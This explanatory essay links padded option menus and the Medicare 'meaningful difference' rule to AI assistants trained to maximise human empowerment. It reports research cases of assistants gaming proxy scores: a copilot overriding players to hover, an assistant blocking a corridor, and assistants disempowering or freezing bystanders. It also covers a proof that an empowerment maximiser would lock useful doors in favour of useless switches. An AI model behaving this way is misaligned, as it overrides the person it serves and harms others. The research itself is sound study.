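Regulators had done little to penalise insurers for directory errors or inadequate networks. ProPublica reports that the New York Attorney General's office found no evidence that the state's insurance regulators had fined any insurer for directory errors. At the federal level, the Lown Institute's *“Ghost networks” abound in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, research shows* says that as of 2024 CMS had not sanctioned any plan for an inadequate network, although some plans left the market after receiving warning letters. Regulators also could not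 rely on patients to report the problem. In the New York findings, only 3 per cent of patients had complained to the state, while 16 per cent had called their insurer.

There is good evidence that a list fills up with unavailable options when nobody checks it, but much weaker evidence that insurers pad their lists to raise a score. Insurers also had less to gain from the regulator than Ana's transport office did. A network adequacy review works more like a minimum requirement than a target, so once a network has enough doctors to pass, extra names mainly help attract customers.

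### The $20 rule

CMS has also tried to stop insurers from offering near-duplicates. In 2010 it adopted a "meaningful difference" requirement (Federal Register, 2010). Starting with plans for 2011, an insurer could not sell several Medicare plans in the same area unless they differed substantially from one another. CMS wanted people to have a wide range of plans without being confused by too many similar ones.

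CMS later described its test for Medicare Advantage in the Federal Register (2017). It applied each plan's charges to the care used by a nationally representative group of people on Medicare, and estimated what a member would pay out of pocket. The estimates for two similar plans from one insurer had to differ by at least $20 per member per month. A health maintenance organization (HMO), which usually covers only doctors in its network, automatically counted as different from a preferred provider organization (PPO), which also covers others at a higher price. A plan with drug coverage also automatically counted as different from one without it.

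The CMS test was a distance measure with a cutoff, much like Pattanaik and Xu's rule of sorting similar options into groups, except that CMS refused to approve a near-duplicate, while under their rule it is just not counted. CMS compared only plans from the same firm, so two insurers could sell identical plans.

CMS deliberately left premiums out of its test. If a different premium had been enough to pass, an insurer could have offered the same plan at two prices, which CMS said would add no benefit or choice for members. Excluding premiums was a sensible precaution against gaming, but it left out something people care about when they choose a plan.

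By 2017 CMS wanted to drop the requirement for Medicare Advantage. Insurers could already charge less for visits to doctors they rated as efficient, and from 2019 they would be able to reduce charges for people with particular conditions, for example by making endocrinologist visits free for diabetics. The test handled such plans badly because it used the lowest charge in each category of care. Suppose one plan charges $10 for any specialist, while another charges $10 for preferred specialists and $60 for the rest. The test would treat their specialist charges as equal.

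An insurer with two plans that differed only in ways the test missed could still pass by making one of them worse. After reviewing insurers' bids, CMS said it was concerned that insurers were cutting benefits or raising charges to pass the test, though it gave no figures. If CMS was right, a rule meant to prevent duplicate plans was giving insurers a reason to offer worse ones, as a bonus for variety would.

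The Medicare Rights Center (2018) objected that many people already felt overwhelmed by the number of plans. It asked CMS to improve and test its online comparison tool before changing the rules. CMS thought better tools would help and did not expect the number of similar plans from the same insurer to increase much.

The requirement ended for Medicare Advantage starting with 2019 plans, as CMS (2018) announced that April. It partly survived in Part D, Medicare's prescription drug program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Submission of bids and related information* (2012) had required an insurer's drug plans to differ significantly in what members paid out of pocket or in how the list of covered drugs was structured. The 2018 rule kept the requirement between basic plans and "enhanced" plans, which offer extra benefits, but removed it among enhanced plans.

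The law firm McDermott's summary, *Flurry of Medicare Advantage and Part D Changes Includes Significant Policy Shifts*, pointed out that insurers could now offer multiple plans with slightly different benefits, aimed at people with particular diseases. A plan designed for diabetics could be a real addition to the menu, but the same freedom also allows an insurer to sell near-copies of one plan.

### More plans, for whatever reason

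The number of plans fell while the requirement was in force and then rose steeply after CMS dropped it.

| Year | Medicare Advantage plans available to the average person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 30 | Federal Register |
| 2017 | 18 | Federal Register |
| 2025 | 42 | Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2024), in *Medicare Advantage 2025 Spotlight* |
| 2026 | 39 | KFF's *Medicare Advantage 2026 Spotlight* (2025) |

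These figures leave out employers' plans and plans restricted to people with special needs.

The early fall had little to do with the requirement. In 2010, 13 of the 30 plans were private fee-for-service plans, and many closed because a 2008 law required them to set up networks of contracted doctors by 2011. By 2017, fewer than one of the 18 plans was private fee-for-service, so the number of other plans stayed at about 17 throughout.

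The later rise fits the repeal better. Freed and colleagues at the health research organization KFF found that the number of plans available to the average person doubled between 2018 and 2025. But other things changed too, and no counties kept the requirement, so there is no comparison group. For example, PPOs grew from 24 to 43 per cent of all plans between 2017 and 2025, and an insurer that added its first PPO alongside an HMO would have passed the old test anyway.

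Insurers' profits probably matter too. The average number of plans available fell from 42 to 39 in 2026 as large insurers withdrew from many areas. KFF reports that UnitedHealthcare, one of the two largest, left 225 counties and entered 14. About 2.6 million people were in plans that closed at the end of 2025 and did not automatically move them to another.

Much of the choice is between plans from the same firm. In 2025 the average person on Medicare could choose from eight firms, with about five plans each. About 58 per cent of people on Medicare lived in a county where at least one firm offered ten or more plans. In Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, which had 87 plans, four firms did. Counties like these are worth checking for duplicates, but the counts don't show that there are any. Applying the old $20 test to the current plans would give a rough idea, although it would miss the same differences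 as before.

Even if many of the plans were near-copies, this would not show that insurers were padding a score. Medicare pays them for the people they enrol, not for the number of plans they offer, and CMS can refuse to renew a plan that keeps failing to attract members. An insurer with ten plans in one county presumably hopes that each will bring in customers. It might offer a different number if CMS paid it for each plan, as Ana's city pays for each way to work.

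### What a longer menu costs the person choosing

When it proposed the repeal, CMS acknowledged research suggesting that a large number of plans may lead people, especially older people, to put off choosing or to stay in their current plan. One study it cited found the problem most worrying for people with impaired decision making. But CMS also reported that people on Medicare don't want anyone to limit their choice of plans.

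Psychologists call this problem choice overload. In its best-known demonstration, shoppers who saw 24 jams on display were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six. Later experiments often found no such effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of virtually zero. But the results varied widely, with a longer menu putting people off in some experiments and making them more likely to choose or more satisfied in others.

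*Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) attributes the variation to how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how uncertain people are about what they want, and what they are trying to achieve. Someone who knows she likes apricot jam can easily find it among 24 jars. Someone choosing among 39 health plans has to compare premiums, charges, doctors and drugs without knowing what illnesses she will have next year. The average effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that Medicare's menus don't cause overload.

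These experiments mostly measured whether people chose and how they felt about it. A padded menu can also harm people by leading them to choose one of the options that pad it. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm who chose from a long menu of health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split the cost of care. For nearly every plan with a low deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts, the extra premium exceeded the most that the lower deductible could save. An employee would therefore have been better off with an otherwise identical high-deductible plan, however ill she became.

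Most employees chose one of the bad buys. Their excess spending was equivalent to 24 per cent of their plans' premiums, and low-income employees were more likely to make this mistake. The counting rule and the best-option rule both assume that a worthless option is harmless because the chooser can ignore it, as Ana would ignore the three-hour bus. But Ana can rule out the bus by reading a timetable, while an employee has to work out what each plan would cost her in a good year and a bad one.

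## AI assistants trained to increase a person's options

Some AI researchers have trained assistants on a score much like the transport office's bonus. The score rises when the person using the assistant can bring about more outcomes. The researchers chose this objective because an assistant often lacks information about what the person wants.

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant infers a person's likely goal from her actions and helps her reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this can fail when people act less rationally than the assistant's model predicts, or when the true goal isn't among the model's candidates. They also wanted the person to stay in charge. If heavy objects block someone's hallway, a robot could carry her to the other end, or it could clear a path and let her walk, which helps wherever she is going.

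### Empowerment as a count of outcomes

The score they used is called empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 using the idea of channel capacity from communication theory. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, sometimes with errors, and its capacity is the most information it can carry, measured in bits. In empowerment, the signal sent is the person's sequence of actions, the signal received is the state of the world some fixed time later, and the channel is the world in between. A person has high empowerment if her choice of actions can make a large difference to the later state.

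In the form that Du and colleagues give, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = the maximum, over all p, of H(S) − H(S | A).

A is a sequence of actions starting from s, S is the state after the last action, and p gives each possible sequence a probability. H(S) is the entropy of the final state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. The probabilities in p are used only to calculate the score and don't have to match how anyone behaves.

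Suppose nothing in the world happens by chance, and the person can reach n distinguishable final states. Knowing her actions then settles the final state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all n states are equally likely, which p can achieve by picking one sequence for each state and giving these sequences equal probability. The entropy is then log₂ n, so

E(s) = log₂ n.

Four reachable outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3. Because the logarithm rises with the number of outcomes, empowerment ranks such situations exactly as the counting rule ranks the sets of reachable outcomes. The two measures differ only in how much each extra outcome adds. The counting rule always adds 1, while empowerment adds 1 bit for the second outcome and about 0.15 bits for the tenth.

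When chance does play a part, empowerment counts only what the person can control. If every bus in Ana's city went to a random destination, she might end up in any of a hundred places, but her empowerment would be zero because it wouldn't matter which bus she took. If she could choose between two destinations, but drivers took her to the wrong one a tenth of the time, she would have about 0.53 bits instead of 1. This fits the definition of an option as something a person gets if she chooses it.

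Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot using goal inference wrongly guesses B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not give her more options, because A is too small for her to fit through and D leads to the same place as C. As in the transport office example, A is an unavailable option and D is a duplicate, but a robot rewarded for each open door would open them too.

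Worthless outcomes still count. If B led to an empty cupboard, it would add as much as a door to the kitchen. A light switch that the person has no reason to touch doubles the number of final states, because every other outcome can now occur with the light on or off. Ten such switches would add ten bits. A proof about a board of toggles formalizes this weakness.

Even the protection against duplicates depends on what the designer chooses to record in the state and how far ahead the designer chooses to look. Suppose Ana can stay at home or take the 40-minute train to work, and the state records only where she is. Over 90 minutes, she has two possible outcomes, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The 50-minute tram adds nothing, since it takes her to the same place. But the three-hour bus raises her empowerment to 1.58 bits, because she would still be on the road after 90 minutes, which counts as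 a third outcome. Over four hours, the bus adds nothing either. If the state also recorded what she had spent, the £3 tram would count as different from the £4 train.

### Trapped among blocks

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person always moved towards a goal. Heavy blocks stood in the way, which the assistant could move but the person could not. The assistant could not see where the goal was. In one version the person started in the centre with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

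| Assistant | Trials in which the person arrived | Average steps in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals without the true one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short list that included the right goal. Without such a list, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed there until time ran out. A real person might have pointed at the block or complained. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, the gap was smaller. Goal inference succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, while empowerment succeeded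 in all of them but was again slower.

In this test, the assistant had no obvious way to inflate the count with places nobody wanted, because the goal could be anywhere and each extra square the person could reach was as likely as any other to be the one she needed. Basteck and Lojkine's argument supports counting options under this assumption of random preferences, which the experimenters built into the grid but which does not hold for buses in Ana's city.

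### The lander that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues needed a faster calculation for a test with real people, so they replaced empowerment with a proxy. They simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measured the variance of the final positions. Variance depends on how spread out the positions are, not on how many there are. If something is equally likely to end at 0 or 10 on a line, the variance is 25, and adding 5 as a third equally likely position lowers it to about 16.7. The proxy therefore shares a fault with the range ranking, under which the transport office had no reason to build a tram that fell between the train and the bus.

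Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override their controls. Each person practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 with each of two copilots, in an order that varied between players. Both copilots received a reward for landing at the right site, though neither was given its location. One also received a small reward for variance.

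Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the variance reward and 17 per cent without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average agreement of 6.4 out of 7 with the reward and 5.55 without it. They reported more control with the reward, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

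The copilot with the variance reward mostly helped by slowing and steadying the craft. When Du and colleagues gave variance too much weight, though, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering was an easy way to raise the score without helping, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and a landed one has finished moving. In the successful version, the bonus for variance was small and the copilot also had a reward for landing. The study is good evidence that increasing control can help when combined with a reward for the task, but it doesn't show that the score works by itself.

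### Measuring choice by watching

Calculating empowerment requires a simulator in which to try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by observation. They proposed three measures of how much choice another agent, the leader, has:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader might be in after a given number of steps.
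- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after that number of steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it when all the possible states are equally likely. In a deterministic environment, entropic choice also equals empowerment if empowerment is calculated using the leader's own policy instead of the best possible mix of actions. Immediate choice equals entropic choice one step ahead, as long as different actions always lead to different states.

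Measuring choice by the leader's habits has the same problem as measuring diversity by what people choose. The transport office could raise measured diversity by slowing down a popular train, and an assistant could likewise raise immediate choice by making the leader's usual path worse.

Franzmeyer and colleagues report a related failure on a small grid. In one layout, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the assistant only had to keep out of the way. Assistants that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards succeeded in both. But when the assistant measured choice only one step ahead and gave later rewards a high weight, it blocked the corridor. The leader would have had fewer directions to move in inside the corridor,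 so keeping it in the open kept its measured choice high. A longer look-ahead would have counted the loss of the squares beyond the blockage.

The assistant in this test raised its score by removing the only option the leader wanted, without adding any worthless ones. Even a monotonic rule for comparing option sets can allow this if the assistant doesn't look far enough ahead when applying it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the method from *AvE* on both layouts. The assistant opened the door when it looked two to five steps ahead and left the corridor clear when it looked one or two steps ahead, so it passed both tests only at two steps. They suspected that the method's calculation included the assistant's own possible states as well as the leader's. An assistant could then raise the score with outcomes that the leader could not choose. To avoid this in their own measures, they calculated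 the leader's entropy with the assistant's actions held fixed.

Their larger tests went better. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than assistants that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this was because a score for choice gives feedback at every step, while the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

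Another experiment comes closer to Ana's problem, because some of the options the assistant could hand out were worthless. At each step it received one unit of each of three resources and could give each unit to either of two consumers or throw it away. Each consumer wanted only two of the three, and the assistant did not know which. When the resources were distributed at random, the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed 34 per cent of the time. Assistants rewarded for giving consumers more choice cut this to between 7 and 8 per cent, about the same as an assistant trained on the consumers' actual preferences.

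Padding a consumer's options with things she would not use should not have helped the assistant in that experiment. The measures depend on what a consumer tends to do, so a resource she never tries to use adds nothing to her measured choice, and giving it to her keeps it from someone else. But this dependence on habit also means that an option someone would take only in an emergency may count for nothing until the emergency comes.

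### When empowerment implies reward

These experiments left open whether giving people more control generally gets them more of what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, offered what they believe is the first formal link. They used "effective empowerment", which measures how much information the person's current action carries about later states when she behaves as she normally does, added up over time with less weight on later steps. Writing E for this quantity and J for the reward she achieves on average across her possible goals, they proved that

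√E ≤ (β/e) J.

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. Rearranging the theorem shows that her average reward, J, is at least (e/β)√E.

The proof has three steps. Over a very long horizon, the direct effect of any single action fades away, so her action today gives information about the distant future only by revealing something about her goal. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information her actions give about her goal. Her actions can give much of that information only if the choice between them substantially affects her reward, which requires that a lot of reward be available.

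The result needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the person favours better actions according to a formula called Boltzmann rationality, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, that every state remains reachable, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Spreading the goals evenly again makes the three-hour bus as likely a goal as the train. The reachability assumption rules out choices that permanently close off others.

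The guaranteed minimum for the average reward can also rise while the actual average falls. If β is 5, increasing E from 0.04 to 0.16 raises the minimum from about 0.11 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem would still hold if the person's actual average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the same time. It therefore doesn't show that an assistant helps each time it raises the score. Because the theorem concerns an average over goals, it also guarantees nothing about the reward for a particular person's goal.

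Myers and colleagues mention a case where increasing people's options could conflict with helping them. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to stop people having children in order to preserve their travel options. Reaching many other ordinary goals also means giving up the chance to do other things.

Their method learns to estimate effective empowerment from experience instead of simulating random actions. On the grid with two blocks, it eventually did about as well as the method from *AvE*, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. They also tested both methods in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players.

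| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the *AvE* assistant scored less than a tenth as much as random actions did. Either variance was a poor guide to what the cook needed, or the assistant failed to learn how to increase variance. Only the first would be an example of a proxy misleading an optimizer, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

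Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people. They also warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might hack the reward, because their method assumes the person and the assistant see the same state.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

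The method starts with finished programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model estimates how probable the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The reasoning is that a person typing predictable text has little influence over what follows, so her next action will matter more if the assistant types that text for her.

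Ellis and colleagues approximate empowerment loosely, using an estimate of the entropy of the next piece of text as an upper limit on the information it carries about the future. But text can be hard to predict without mattering. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "amount", and the program would work the same either way. The method would treat this as a decision worth leaving to her, although the two names are duplicate options.

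The first test of the assistant used another language model as the programmer, on 554 competition problems. With one small model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of the problems, compared with at most 7 per cent for the reported alternatives. These included versions trained to suggest a fixed number of words or word fragments, so the advantage did not come just from keeping suggestions short.

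Eighteen people then each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
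| Average suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

If people had no preference, a majority this large for the new assistant would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. Participants also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but with 18 people that could easily be chance. The results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves less to undo, but they don't show whether it helped them finish more problems.

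The assistant also had no opportunity to pad a programmer's options with useless ones, because it learned from fixed texts and never received a reward for changing her situation. An assistant that wrote whole programs and earned a reward for the number of things its user could do next could discover that adding twenty useless functions might increase that number.

### Whose options?

Each of these measures covers one person or group, and an assistant can increase one person's options by reducing someone else's. The transport office could give Ana a faster bus by closing the road that her brother Luis cycles on, and Ana's score would not reflect his loss.

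*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on randomly generated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The user and the bystander each moved towards their own goals, and boxes could block them. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts for each level of ability, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

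| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two objectives. For assistants that maximised empowerment, the range was 27 to 56 per cent. The 96 per cent figure comes from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could stop the bystander moving for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

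Their definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would lower their empowerment in about half the layouts, so rates near 50 per cent don't show that assistants tend to harm bystanders. The large gap between objectives in the last two rows is better evidence, because it shows that the choice of objective affected the rate on the same layouts.

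Some of the harm was still obvious in individual cases. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander never helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it there counted as disempowerment.

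These assistants could rearrange boxes and, in one condition, freeze the bystander, but they had no easy way to add new outcomes. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant takes options from one person to benefit another. A measure could reward this even if every option it counted were valuable.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under this reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and acknowledge that nothing about the grid determines what the weights should be.

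## When more options leave every goal out of reach

Few of the assistants in these experiments could add outcomes that nobody wanted, so the experiments couldn't show whether an assistant rewarded for increasing someone's options would do so. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that such an assistant can earn a higher score by giving a person a board of useless switches than by letting her reach her goals.

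### Four doors and seven switches

Suppose Ana stands in a hall with seven switches on the wall and doors to four rooms. The switches do nothing she cares about. She wants to be in one of the rooms, and the assistant doesn't know which. At each step she can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and once she enters a room she stays there.

The assistant has to choose between a setting where the switches work but the doors are locked and one where the doors open but the switches don't work.

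Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that covers the whole history, not just the final state. When nothing happens by chance, this score is log₂ of the number of different histories the person could produce.

With the switches on, one of eight things can happen at each step: Ana flips one of the seven switches, or nothing changes, because trying a locked door has the same result as waiting. Over three steps that makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

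| Setting | Histories | Score | Final states | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on, doors locked | 512 | 9 bits | 64 | none |
| Doors open, switches dead | 13 | 3.7 bits | 5 | all four |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore lock the doors. It would do the same if it counted only final states, since Ana can leave the switches in 64 arrangements but can end up in only five places. The counting rule would also rank the switches higher.

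With N goals, m switches and T steps, the two scores are

T log₂(m + 1) for the switches, and log₂(NT + 1) for the doors.

The gap between the scores can grow without limit, through either more steps or more switches. With seven switches, each extra step adds 3 bits to the switches' score but less and less to the doors' score, so after ten steps the scores are 30 bits and about 5.4. Adding switches raises only the switches' score. Over three steps, 1,023 switches would score 30 bits, while the doors would still score 3.7. The switches always score higher if they outnumber the goals, and with three steps and four goals, even two switches are enough.

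### What the proof depends on

The assistant locks the doors only because it can't open them and also leave the switches on. If it could, and the switches also worked from inside the rooms, Ana could produce 1,280 histories, and an assistant maximising empowerment would open every door. The switches would add histories that are of no use to her, but they would do her no harm as long as she could ignore them.

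So the danger arises when useful and useless options draw on the same limited resource, as they did with the transport office's budget. That could easily happen in software, where a screen has room for only so many buttons.

Useless outcomes are easy to find. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. For example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. An assistant could therefore probably find useless outcomes to pad the option set with in almost any realistic setting, but this doesn't make it likely that the padding would displace anything useful.

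The result is consistent with the theorem of Myers and colleagues, which in effect assumes that Ana is as likely to want any given arrangement of the switches as to want to be in the kitchen. Their score also depends on how the person normally behaves. If Ana only ever tried doors, then locking them would leave her actions with no effect, and the switches would add nothing to the assistant's score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend their warning to this method, but whether the warning applies depends on Ana's habits. If she started flicking switches out of boredom, the switches could raise the score again.

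This is a constructed example, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues didn't train an assistant on it. They disclose that Anthropic's AI model Claude carried out the derivations, although this one is short enough to check by hand. The copilot that hovered instead of landing is a milder case from a real experiment. It kept useful options open for too long but didn't replace them with useless ones.

An AI that maximised a person's options would pad them if it were scored on empowerment, could pad with little effort and optimised well. If padding also competed with the person's real options, the AI might take those away. How often that competition would arise with real assistants is an open question.

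### What an observer could learn

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If G is the goal and ξ is the history of states, then

goal revelation = H(G) − H(G | ξ),

the observer's uncertainty about the goal beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

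If Ana is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. When the doors are open, she walks into the room she wants and the observer learns her goal, so revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. When the doors are locked, she tries a door and nothing in the house changes, whichever room she wanted, so revelation is zero even though empowerment is 9 bits.

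Revelation would still be a bad target. Suppose there are only two rooms, and trying a door gets Ana into the room she wants nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves her in the hall. Revelation is 0.9 bits. Then someone rewires the house so that each door leads to the other room, and Ana keeps trying the same doors. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out which room she wanted, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but she never gets into that room. A real person would soon learn to use the other door. The proof holds her behaviour fixed, so it applies best to people who can't work out what has changed.

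A guarantee holds in the opposite direction, because if Ana usually reaches her goal, an observer can usually guess it from where she ends up. If she has four equally likely goals and would reach each one 90 per cent of the time, revelation must be at least 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this using Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain someone can be if their guesses are usually right.

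### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations to see how far the measures agree in situations that weren't designed to make them disagree. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person could choose among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Her goal was one of these outcomes, and she always took the action most likely to produce it.

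In 57.8 per cent of the environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the state with the most goal revelation. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they call it close to a coin flip. On average, the state with the most revelation was at about the 98th percentile for empowerment. It was less often the state where the person had the best average chance of reaching her goal, with the two matching in 41.8 per cent of environments.

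As the paper notes, the setup favoured agreement. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had rewired the outcomes. Adding useless switches or rewiring the outcomes could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulations therefore show that empowerment can be a fair guide when there are no useless options to inflate it. Even then, agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes rose, and a realistic environment would have far more of both.

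### Counting goals instead of outcomes

An obvious repair is to count the goals a person could reach and ignore everything else she could bring about. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed a score of this kind, here called goal-based power. (Heitzig also co-wrote the proof about the switches, so the criticism of empowerment comes partly from the designer of a rival.) The score is

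I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, added up over every goal g on a list of possible goals.

C(g) is the chance that the person would reach goal g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. It is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she has no chance of reaching it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and sets how much the score favours reliable routes to a goal over uncertain ones.

The assistant needs a list of goals and a model of how she would act if she had each one. It doesn't try to work out which goal she has.

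If the list contains only the four rooms, opening the doors gives Ana four goals she can reach for certain. The sum is 4, so she scores 2 bits. Locking the doors makes every C(g) zero, so her score is log₂ 0, or minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite scores by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. Being in the hall would then count as a fifth goal, and Ana would score 0 bits with the doors locked and up to 2.3 with them open. With either list, an assistant maximising the score would open the doors, however many switches there were.

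Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Power must rise smoothly whenever any goal becomes easier to reach, and must also satisfy these conditions:

- *Neutrality.* Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are.
- *Independence.* If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
- *Unreachable goals.* Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
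- *Reliability.* Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- *Delay.* Reducing every C(g) by the same proportion doesn't change how situations rank.
- *Additivity.* If two situations don't affect each other, a person who is in both has the sum of the two amounts of power.

The first three conditions imply that the score depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Reliability and delay require each term to be a power of C(g) with an exponent above 1, and additivity requires taking the logarithm of the sum. The axioms for C(g) constrain its form less, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form that satisfies those axioms.

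They suggest setting ζ to 2. If a person can bring about any of k goals for certain, her score is log₂ k. If each goal comes about with probability 1/k whatever she does, her score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. With four goals, these scores are 2 bits and −2 bits.

They also propose a way to combine several people's scores that protects those with the least power, which is relevant to the bystander problem that Yang and colleagues studied. At a moderate setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for the other losing her only bit.

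### Why the best menu has about 19 options

Empowerment never falls when a person gains options, but goal-based power can, because Heitzig and Potham allow for people choosing badly.

Suppose an assistant can offer Ana any number of options, k, each leading to a different goal on the list. She follows the Boltzmann formula, with the goal she wants worth 1 and the others worth 0. She is then e^β times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other one. β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 3, the ratio is about 20 to 1. Her chance of getting what she wants is

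C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

This is the same for all k goals, so her power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C.

Adding an option increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives the best menu size:

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options offered | Chance that Ana gets the one she wants | Goal-based power |
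|---|---|---|
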